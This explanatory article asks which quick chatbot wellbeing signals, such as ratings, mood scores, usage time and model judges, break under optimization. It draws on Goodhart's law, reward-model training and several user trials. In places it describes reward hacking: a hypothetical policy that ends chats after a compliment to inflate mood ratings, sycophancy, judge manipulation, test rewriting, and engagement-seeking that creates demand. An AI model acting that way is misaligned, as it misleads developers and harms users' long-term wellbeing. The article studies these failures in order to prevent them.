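# Predicting Before Training Which Chatbot Wellbeing Proxies Will Break Under Optimization

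## What is a wellbeing proxy, and what does it mean for one to break?

A wellbeing proxy is a quick signal, such as a thumbs-up or a mood rating after a chat, that stands in for how the chatbot's user fares over the following weeks or months. That later outcome is the target. Developers rely on proxies because they need a number soon after each reply, both to compare versions of a chatbot and to train it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. A mood rating, for example, may track wellbeing quite well in ordinary conversations but stop tracking it after training on that rating has changed the conversations. The practical question is whether a developer can predict, before a full training run, which proxies will break in this way.

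*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper urging providers to offer a chatbot mode that serves users' long-term interests, uses "wellbeing" to mean the extent to which an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer run, which is different from feeling better at the end of the chat. The outcomes it lists include less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Psychologists already have questionnaires for several of these.

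### How a chatbot learns from a score

A chatbot begins as a language model trained to continue text. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT: the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using its reward signals, and training makes high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those signals in a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days.

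The model under training is the policy. For any prompt it gives each possible reply some probability, and training moves those probabilities around.

People cannot rate every reply the policy tries out, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the common method, which starts with pairs of replies in which a person has picked the better one. The reward model gives each reply a number r, and developers fit it so that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The training score is then r. The reward model thus stands in for the rating, which itself stands in for the user's later life, and either substitution can go wrong independently of the other.

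Developers rarely let the policy chase r without restraint. In the standard formula they look for the policy π that maximizes

average r − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the policy before this stage of training and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. A large λ keeps the policy close to home. A small λ lets it go a long way for a slightly higher score. Optimization pressure is this distance, loosely speaking: how far training or selection pushes a model towards high proxy scores.

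Best-of-n selection is a simple way to apply optimization pressure without training. A developer draws n replies from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an upper bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n on how far the selected output can diverge from the policy's original output. The bound is 0.64 for four draws and 3.6 for a hundred, so the pressure grows slowly with the number of draws.

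### Why later wellbeing cannot be the score

How users fare in three months is hard to train on because the outcomes arrive late and developers can seldom observe them at scale. Anderson and colleagues describe the obstacle as a credit-assignment problem, meaning it is difficult to work out which of many actions led to a result. As the time horizon lengthens, feedback also gets sparser and noisier, and training drifts towards whatever signal is dense and available.

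Suppose someone has forty chats with a chatbot over two months, with fifteen replies in each, and then fills in one life-satisfaction questionnaire. The developer has one score with which to judge 600 replies. The user may have changed jobs or fallen ill during those two months, and the score can't separate the effects of these events from the chatbot's. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly a year, or about one every ten weeks. At that pace, the company would also have replaced the model by the time it measured a three-month outcome.

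Anderson and colleagues describe a case in which scoring each reply separately misses the harm. A user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting answer, that the other person is probably busy, is not wrong, and a rater comparing single replies may well prefer it. Weeks of such answers can delay the user from looking honestly at the situation, but no rating of a single reply reflects that delay.

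Training on long-term outcomes is still possible in principle, and Anderson and colleagues sketch three ways to get nearer to it. Raters could score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping a user to live with uncertainty. A model could learn to predict how a conversation will turn out from its first part. Or developers could wait, gather outcomes and compare whole conversations, which is the most expensive option. The first two methods still produce proxies, though perhaps better ones. Somebody has to check the behavioural markers against real outcomes, and predicted outcomes are only as accurate as the model that predicts them. The paper also discusses critics who think long-term measurement is too noisy and too intrusive to serve as a training target. Anderson and colleagues accept that it is difficult, but reply that developers currently train on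 engagement and retention instead, which also shapes people's lives and is not audited.

### What breaking means

A proxy breaks when further optimization raises its score while the target stops improving or gets worse. Wahi gives a version that one can check from one training step to the next. Write Ĵ(π) for the policy's average proxy score and J(π) for its average on the target. The warning sign is

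Ĵ(πₜ₊₁) > Ĵ(πₜ) while J(πₜ₊₁) < J(πₜ).

This covers only the case in which the target falls. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Both count as breaking here, but the difference matters in practice because a harmful proxy hurts people, while a useless one wastes a training run.

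Wahi reports a case of the useless kind from a production system for finding defects. A prompt change raised a model judge's approval rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt simply used the judge's favoured vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

J is an idealization, as Wahi admits. No one has direct access to wellbeing, so a study has to put something in its place, and a follow-up questionnaire has errors of its own. Claims that a proxy broke are therefore claims about two measurements coming apart, one of which the investigators have decided to trust more. (Medical statisticians, who call a short-term stand-in a surrogate, have formal conditions for when to trust one.)

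A proxy can be imperfect without breaking. A mood rating that always came out exactly one point too high would still be safe to optimize, because it would put replies in the right order. Failure also doesn't follow a single pattern. Wahi points to work by Khalaf and colleagues on best-of-n selection and related methods, in which the target can improve throughout, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or decline and later recover.

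### Three replies to one question

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example that shows most of the problem. Its three answers are abstract, so here they are written as replies to the user who wants reassurance and has just asked whether a date who has gone silent still likes them. The steady reply says that silence is hard to read and asks what the user would want to do if it continued. The tip list offers generic advice about texting. The promise assures the user that the date is certainly smitten.

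| Reply | Chance before optimization | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady reply | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Tip list | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Promise | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that raters happen to reward. The promise has a lot of that feature, so it scores highest, just above the steady reply.

Before any optimization, average quality is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. The proxy tracks true quality well at this point, with a correlation of about 0.88 across the policy's replies, because nearly all of them are either the steady reply or the tip list, and the proxy ranks those two correctly. Once the policy fully maximizes the proxy, it gives the promise every time, and average quality falls to 0.4.

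What happens on the way down is more instructive than the endpoint. For the training formula above, Gans shows that the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For these three replies that gives:

| λ (smaller means more pressure) | Share of replies that are the promise | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
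|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Optimization at first greatly improves quality by removing the tip list. Quality peaks near λ = 0.035. Past that point, the proxy can rise further only by replacing steady replies with promises, and each replacement raises the proxy by 0.02 and lowers quality by 0.5. Best-of-n selection follows the same pattern. With four draws, average quality reaches 0.844, so a developer who stopped testing there would see only the improvement. By nineteen draws, average quality is below its starting value, and at a hundred it is 0.47.

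### Four ways to fail

The promise is one way a proxy can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways, which require different kinds of advance warning.

Regressional failure comes from noise. A user who slept badly gives a low mood rating whatever the chatbot wrote. A developer who keeps the replies with the highest ratings therefore keeps some that helped and some that happened to reach people on good days. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, and the top scorers are better than average but less good than their scores suggest. Every inexact measure has this problem. On its own it is fairly mild. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, calls it the easiest form to beat, since one can estimate the noise and mark the high scores down. However, its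 mildness depends on how often the noise is extreme. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results in which optimization stays useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become relatively more common.

Extremal failure happens outside the range in which anyone tested the proxy. Suppose a developer checks mood ratings against follow-up surveys in ordinary logs, where the chatbot agrees with its users about half the time, and finds that a little more agreement goes with better moods and better follow-ups. Training on mood then yields a policy that agrees every time, a pattern absent from the logs. At that extreme, better moods may no longer go with better follow-ups, either because the original relationship was only a straight-line approximation to a curve or because it changes altogether past some boundary.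 Wang and colleagues expect strong optimization to reach such extremes, because it pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than failure from noise, since the change can be sharp and ordinary data give little hint of it.

A proxy can also rest on a correlation that is not causal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), give the example of length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy optimized against it then writes longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal failure, in which a correlation that held under observation breaks when someone intervenes. Chatbot logs are full of such correlations, and deploying a new policy is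 always an intervention on the people who talk to it. Causal failure would look much like regressional failure in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, so it would be hard to tell from the scores which one had occurred.

The remaining type, adversarial failure, involves an agent that responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's stock example is the supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. If a chatbot's users are asked to rate their mood when a conversation ends, a policy that learns to end conversations right after a compliment, before the difficult subject comes up, will get better ratings without helping anyone. It is debatable whether such a policy has goals of its own, as the definition requires, but the ratings mislead the developer either way. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect this type in their experiments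 because their models were too weak to attempt it, and they cautioned that their results might not extend to models that could. That limit no longer holds across the field. Wang and colleagues list judge manipulation and the rewriting of tests among the patterns in their 2026 survey.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together, and the promise is an example. It scores well because of a feature that has no causal link to quality. It is also rare at first, appearing in about one in fifty ordinary replies.

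### What there is to predict

"Before training" here means before the full run that produces the model users will meet. Small trial runs on the same proxy are allowed, so long as nobody deploys the result. *SimHack* (2026), a paper on forecasting when a model will start to exploit its reward, uses a similar rule, under which the forecaster may learn from reference runs but may not execute the target run. It forecasts onset, the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled attempts exploit the score. The same initial policy reached onset at substantially different times under different training recipes, which suggests that examining the starting model alone is not enough to make the forecast.

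A forecaster might try to predict whether a proxy breaks at all, at what optimization pressure it breaks, or which of several candidates breaks first. In the example of the three replies, the proxy breaks under enough pressure, but knowing this is unhelpful in practice because a developer who keeps λ at 0.035 or above never sees the failure. Someone committed to a single proxy needs to know the pressure at which it breaks, while someone choosing among five can get by with knowing the order in which they break, which may be easier to predict correctly.

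Ranking proxies by how soon they will break still requires a suitable test. If the promise in Gans's example scores 0.70 on the proxy instead of 0.64, the proxy breaks much sooner under training. Quality then peaks at 0.817, near λ = 0.07, and drops below its starting value at about λ = 0.033, compared with about 0.008 for the original proxy. The proxy's correlation with quality in ordinary traffic falls only from 0.88 to 0.82. Best-of-n selection can't reveal the difference because it uses only the order of the scores. Both proxies rank the promise first and the tip list last, so they produce identical curves at every n.

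## How closely do the available signals track users' later wellbeing?

Developers can choose among six kinds of quick signal, which differ in what they record and in how soon they become available.

| Wellbeing proxy | What it records | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up rating | Whether a user liked one reply | Seconds after the reply |
| Mood after a chat | How good or bad the user feels at that moment | Minutes after the chat |
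| Time spent and return visits | How long and how often someone uses the chatbot | Days to weeks |
| Short psychological scale | Answers to a few questions about, say, loneliness or anxiety, often covering the past week or two | Whenever the user fills it in |
| Text classifier | Whether a message or conversation contains a certain cue, such as signs of dependence | As soon as the text exists |
| Model judge with a wellbeing rubric | How well a reply meets written criteria for serving the user | As soon as the text exists |

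Any of these signals might track later wellbeing across people without tracking it across chatbots. Suppose cheerful people give more thumbs-ups and also have better months. Thumbs-ups would then predict who is doing well, but training a chatbot to collect more of them might not improve anyone's wellbeing. Because training changes the chatbot, not the users, a developer needs to know whether chatbots that score higher on a signal also leave their users better off. Testing this requires giving different chatbots to similar people and measuring their wellbeing later, which is slow and expensive. Much of the evidence comes only from comparing people who differ on a signal.

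### Ratings and mood after a chat

The closest thing to such an experiment on ratings and mood is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, by adding or subtracting a steering vector, which is a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. Adding it made replies warm, personal and relationship-seeking, while subtracting it made them cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants rated the chatbot and their own mood after each conversation. Before and after the four weeks, they also filled in standard scales for depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection, which the researchers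 combined into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

The table gives the average difference between people who used the warm versions and people who used the cold ones.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness, rated after each chat | +7.4 points | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| Likeability, rated after each chat | +5.4 points | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| Helpfulness, rated after each chat | +0.2 points | −1.9 to 2.3 |
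| Mood after each chat | +2.5 points | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The warm versions scored better on engagingness, likeability and mood, yet their users were no better off at the end of the month. The interval for emotional health excludes an advantage of more than about 0.05 standard deviations, which is tiny. This resembles the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the proxy is useless but not harmful. However, the trial varied one trait rather than training a chatbot on the ratings. Training could raise the same ratings by other means, with better or worse results.

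Ratings were highest for moderate warmth, at a steering strength of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1, and lower at the extreme. A developer choosing among the five versions by engagingness would therefore have picked the moderately warm one, which also produced the most attachment. The researchers measured attachment mainly as sadness when the conversations ended. They estimated that the median model released in 2025 already behaved like a model steered at about 0.28.

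Early ratings were a poor guide to later ratings. People rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth, because they tired of the warm chatbots and grew to like the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the kind of short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

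Helpfulness ratings did not show this pattern and may deserve more attention. The researchers also randomized the topic, assigning some participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and others to discuss UK politics. Emotional conversations were more likeable on average (+2.1 points) but less helpful (−4.3 points), and the people who had them finished the month with slightly worse emotional health (−0.06 standard deviations, interval −0.11 to −0.01). Likeability and emotional health therefore moved in opposite directions. Helpfulness matched emotional health in both comparisons, with no difference between warm and cold chatbots and slightly lower ratings for emotional topics. Two comparisons are too few to recommend a proxy, and people might find political talk more helpful because it contains more facts.

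Of these measures, the likeability rating is the most like a thumbs-up, but the two are not very similar, because a thumbs-up judges one reply and comes only from users who bother to click.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,302 UK residents who each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The study combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score, measured before the chat, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. Straight after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02 and was indistinguishable from zero. A developer who compared the two kinds of conversation using only the scores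 taken straight after the chat would have preferred hobbies because of a difference that didn't last. This would have happened even though the questionnaires included established scales for depression and anxiety.

Another possible signal from the same trial is whether people follow a chatbot's advice. About 76% of those who discussed a personal problem later said they had followed the advice, and their wellbeing had improved more than that of people who hadn't. But the improvement was at least as large among people who followed advice about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were already ready to change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Training a chatbot to get its advice followed would therefore rely on a correlation that may have little to do with the advice.

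Users may also rate a chatbot highly because it is sycophantic, agreeing with them when the facts don't justify it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalized chatbots, cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which several models gave more sycophantic advice than crowdsourced humans did. Follow-up experiments found that such advice can affect how people feel about their relationships. Anderson and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that sycophantic models lowered users' intentions to act considerately towards others and increased their dependence on the chatbot. These findings are more troubling than a lack of effect because they point to harm, but they still concern intentions and feelings. Researchers would need to check whether the relationships themselves were worse some months later.

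### Time spent and return visits

Companies record time spent automatically, and more time spent appears to go with worse wellbeing. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. With starting levels accounted for, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the trial (regression coefficient 0.03), socialized less with other people (−0.05), and scored higher on emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04).

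The researchers did not assign the amount of time, however, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. They did assign the version, and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If time itself caused harm, the engaging voice should have left people worse off. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with the Media Lab, reports that it did not lead to more negative outcomes than the neutral voice or text. At equal usage, Fang and colleagues found its users slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, although the advantages of voice faded with longer daily use.

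People who spent more time with the chatbot had worse outcomes, but versions of the chatbot with higher average use did not. Use differed between versions by less than two minutes a day, which may be too little to reveal harm, and the trial can't show what would happen if a developer doubled usage. It does show that the correlation across people is a poor estimate of how designing a chatbot to increase use would affect wellbeing.

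The longest follow-up has the same weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about twelve months later. Its scale for interaction intensity covers daily time as well as habits and feelings, such as whether the user would be sorry to lose the chatbots. Its wellbeing score is the average of six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging.

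The main result is an indirect association of about −0.03 between intensity at the start and later wellbeing, calculated by multiplying two associations. People one standard deviation higher on intensity at the start were 0.42 standard deviations higher on it a year later. Each standard deviation of later intensity was associated with wellbeing 0.08 standard deviations lower, after adjusting for wellbeing at the start. The indirect associations for using chatbots as companions and for confiding in them were each about −0.02. Once the model included later intensity, intensity at the start had no clear association of its own with later wellbeing (−0.03, interval −0.13 to 0.06).

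These numbers are small, and the second link relates two answers from the same survey. People who had a bad year may have turned to the chatbot because of it. In a robustness check, Zhang and colleagues replaced the follow-up measure of use with simulated values for earlier in the year, and the association weakened as those values moved closer to the start. Heavier users spent less time with people in person, which fits the team's explanation that chatbots displace human company, but the team measured that time only at follow-up. Only 37% of participants came back, and those with higher wellbeing at the start were less likely to return. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but it can't fully make up for the missing participants.

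A different problem with return visits is that a chatbot can make people want to come back without offering them anything more. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users of the warm versions felt more sadness when conversations ended (+6.0 points) and had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship (+5.8 points), even as the chatbots' advantage in appeal shrank. Across the trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one additional person would develop this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one.

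*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which draws on a 28-day ChatGPT trial, also reports that talking to AI changes where people prefer to seek support, even when they had not chosen to use it. A developer who trains for return visits may therefore be training the chatbot to create demand. Neither trial tested this with free use over many months, so it is uncertain how often stated intentions lead to visits.

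### Short psychological scales

Scales are the closest of the six signals to the target, and most of these studies use them to represent it. A developer could also use one early, for instance by asking about loneliness after a week in order to predict how users will be doing in six months. The prediction would probably be good, for an unhelpful reason. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness at the start predicted loneliness four weeks later with a coefficient of 0.88. Among Character.AI users, wellbeing at the start predicted wellbeing a year later with a standardized coefficient of 0.75. People who are lonely in March tend to be lonely in June, whatever chatbot they use. A scale can therefore forecast very well who will be lonely and still be nearly useless for choosing between two chatbots, whose effects are far smaller than the differences between people. (Random error in the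 answers makes this harder still.)

Asking users whether a chatbot has helped them can give different results from measuring their wellbeing separately. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They asked participants whether the daily task had helped or harmed their social lives, and also gave them an 18-question scale of social health that did not mention the task. Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also believed it had helped them more, and this correlation rose from 0.61 in the first week to 0.71 in the third. But seeing the chatbot as humanlike had no detectable relationship with their scores on the social health scale. If a developer trained a chatbot on users' answers to "is this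 chatbot good for your relationships?", the easiest way to raise the score might be to make the chatbot seem more human.

Overall, the Replika and word-game groups did not differ in loneliness or social health, but the trial was small. With 155 people completing it, about 78 in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations, by a standard power calculation. It could easily have missed effects several times larger than those Kirk and colleagues could exclude.

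Different wellbeing scales can also give different results for the same chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app for students. The app supported positive feelings such as calm but had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or anger. In the MIT Media Lab trial, people assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. The choice of scale therefore determines whether personal conversations look beneficial, and a developer who trains on a single scale is choosing which parts of wellbeing count.

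### Classifiers and model judges

Text classifiers are attractive at scale because they need nothing from the user. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 of them by asking a language model to answer questions about a conversation with yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. If a relevant one flags a conversation, narrower classifiers check for particular cues, such as a user seeking support or a chatbot using a pet name. In the basic version, one positive message marks the whole conversation as positive, so long conversations produce more false positives.

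Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and found that the results correlated with users' survey answers. They present the output as a description of usage patterns, not a precise reading of any one conversation. This caution is sensible because the patterns depend heavily on who uses voice and who uses text. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most of the classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the controlled trial, where researchers decided who used voice, OpenAI reports that text users showed more emotional cues per message. Part of this reversal may come from counting by message instead of by conversation, and the rest from the kinds of people and conversations that voice attracts when users can choose. A developer who used the platform figures to judge the effect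 of voice could get its direction wrong.

Emotional use was also concentrated in a small group of heavy users, and the joint summary warns that platform-wide averages may hide it.

The team also ran the classifiers over the trial's 31,857 conversations to look for relationships with users' self-reports. This is the right kind of data, but the relationships are again comparisons between different people, so they can't establish that training a chatbot to avoid the cues would leave its users better off.

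Model judges score how good a reply is for the user. To build one, Luettgau and colleagues had licensed clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors write rubrics and grade sample advice, then trained a small model to predict the grades. It placed advice on the correct one of five harm levels 70% of the time and separated safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy. These figures measure agreement with professionals, not whether users who receive low-scoring advice do worse. The trial could not test that because the software replaced harmful replies before participants saw them. This was the right decision ethically, but it leaves a lasting difficulty, because testing a judge of harm against real outcomes would require showing users advice that might harm them.

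Wellbeing benchmarks such as HumaneBench, which score a chatbot on a fixed set of test conversations, have the same gap. Zhang and colleagues cite two more from 2026, AICompanionBench and CompanionHarm, as work on detecting harm within individual conversations with AI companions. They argue that risk can build up over many conversations even when no single one is harmful. Anderson and colleagues likewise consider offline benchmarks informative about immediate quality but weak on delayed consequences. To validate a benchmark, researchers would have to give similar people chatbots with different scores and compare how those people are doing months later. Without such a comparison, it is unknown whether a benchmark's score tracks users' outcomes, even if its judge's ratings match those of human raters.

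Kirk and colleagues came close to testing one rubric against users' later wellbeing, largely by accident. They used GPT-4.1 to score how relationship-seeking 100 commercial and open models were, on a scale from 1 to 10, and scored their own steered versions the same way. Users of high-scoring versions became more attached, but after four weeks their emotional health was no different. A rubric that penalized relationship-seeking would therefore have predicted attachment, but it would not have identified a chatbot whose users were less anxious or depressed.

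### Why some studies find a benefit

Other researchers report clear benefits, including De Freitas and colleagues in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). Zhang and colleagues cite several more studies in which people felt supported or less lonely. These findings need not contradict the null results, because the studies differ in length and in what they compared the chatbot with.

Study duration matters because the early effects fade. Zhang and colleagues class the work by De Freitas and colleagues among short-term experiments and field studies. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the lift in mood from warm chatbots declined session by session over the month, and Luettgau and colleagues found that the lift from talking about hobbies had gone at the follow-up. A study that stopped on the first day would correctly report a benefit, but this is a different outcome from the one a developer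 hopes to improve over months. Even a few hours' benefit may still matter a great deal to someone who is desperate that evening.

The comparison group can change the conclusion even when the duration is the same. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks of the MIT Media Lab trial, and a company could present that as good news. Fang and colleagues caution that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the fall. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is a clearer case, because emotional conversations looked mildly harmful when compared with daily conversations about politics. In a separate study, the researchers followed 1,506 other people who had a single conversation and then none for a month. Compared with that group, the emotional conversations made no difference and the political ones appeared to help. On that reading, people who talked to a chatbot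 about their feelings missed a small benefit they could have had from talking about something else. The researchers did not randomize people between the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Trials also assign people to conversations that users would normally seek out for themselves. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports that AI support comes out better only for people who choose it. If so, randomized trials may understate how much chatbots help the people who turn to them for comfort. Trials may also miss the worst harms, because they recruit from the general population. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, between 6% and 8% of people in each condition had crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety by the follow-up, with similar rates whatever they had talked about. This result is reassuring about a single supervised conversation, but it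 provides little evidence about people in crisis who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

### Which links anyone has measured

The best-supported result in this area comes from a single trial, which directly compared versions of one model that differed in one trait. Over four weeks, a chatbot could raise both its ratings of appeal and users' mood after a chat without improving their emotional or social health. Another measurement compared wellbeing scores taken straight after a single chat across conversation topics, and the difference between topics did not last three weeks.

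Time spent and intensity of use correlate slightly negatively with later wellbeing, and early scores on a psychological scale predict later scores well. Both results come only from comparing different people, so neither is enough to predict what a chatbot trained on the signal would do.

For the remaining signals, the link to later wellbeing is mostly an assumption. Thumbs-ups are suspect because they resemble likeability ratings. The support for classifiers and rubric judges comes from their agreement with human readers and a reasonable belief that advice professionals approve of is good for people. Even the measured links provide limited evidence about long-term wellbeing, because the randomized trials lasted only weeks and the one study that followed users for a year did not control what they used.

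## What does measurement noise predict about a proxy?

A proxy can correlate weakly with later wellbeing because the two are barely related, or because they are closely related but measured with a lot of random error. Collecting more ratings reduces that error, but it doesn't help if the proxy measures the wrong thing. Statisticians distinguish the two cases by estimating how much of the variation in each measure is random error.

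### Reliability and the noise ceiling

Think of each measurement X as a true value T plus an error e. The true value is the average answer a person would give if one could ask the same question many times over without the person remembering. Reliability is the share of the variation in the measurements that comes from true values:

reliability = variance of T ÷ variance of X.

It runs from 0, where the measurements are pure noise, to 1, where they contain no error.

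Now take a mood rating X and a follow-up wellbeing survey Y. If their errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other, the errors add nothing to the covariance of X and Y. They do widen the spread of both measures, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two spreads. Since the true spread equals the observed spread times the square root of the reliability,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

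A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the highest correlation we can expect to observe is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, called the noise ceiling. With reliabilities of 0.6 for the mood rating and 0.8 for the survey, the ceiling is √0.48, or about 0.69. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.35 by this ceiling gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.51. The psychologist Charles Spearman published this method, the correction for attenuation, in 1904. In this example, noise lowers the observed correlation, but mood and wellbeing would be only moderately correlated even with perfect measurement.

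### What selection does to a noisy score

Suppose a developer applies best-of-16 selection to mood ratings. If the ratings are normally distributed, the highest of 16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If ratings and survey scores are also jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.35, the expected gain on the survey is 0.35 × 1.77 = 0.62 standard deviations. The gap between the two gains is called shrinkage, and it grows with the number of draws.

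| Replies drawn | Gain in mood rating (standard deviations) | Expected gain on the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.13 |

With 16 draws, a mood rating with no error would raise the survey gain to about 0.80. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from the true correlation, which is only 0.51.

In this model, the survey gain keeps rising however many replies the developer draws. A straight line links the proxy to the outcome, and independent noise multiplies their true correlation by a positive number, which flattens the line without changing the sign of its slope. The model therefore predicts disappointing gains but never a reversal. Noise can do more damage when extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

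A noise estimate alone therefore can't show whether a proxy will become harmful. Every reply in Gans's example has a fixed proxy score, so a retest would find a reliability of exactly 1, yet that proxy still broke under enough optimization pressure.

### How noisy the usual measures are

Researchers can't observe true values directly, so they estimate reliability by measuring the same people twice. If the errors are independent and the true values haven't changed, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals the reliability. In practice, people remember their first answers, which raises the correlation, and their lives change, which lowers it. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* reports a correlation of 0.66 between scores on a five-question life satisfaction scale taken six years apart, and some of the gap between 0.66 and 1 must be real change.

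The same scale is more reliable over shorter gaps. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* (Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues, 2014) cites retest correlations of about 0.8 for the scale and about 0.60 for a single question on life satisfaction. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* cites a higher average for single questions, 0.72, from four large national studies. Feelings are less stable. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* reports a retest reliability of 0.54 after four to seven weeks for a German scale that asks how often people have felt angry, worried, happy or sad in the past four weeks. Much of this instability may be real change in how people felt, but a passing mood still counts as error for a developer trying to forecast wellbeing months later. The 0.6 in the worked example is probably too high for one mood rating after one chat.

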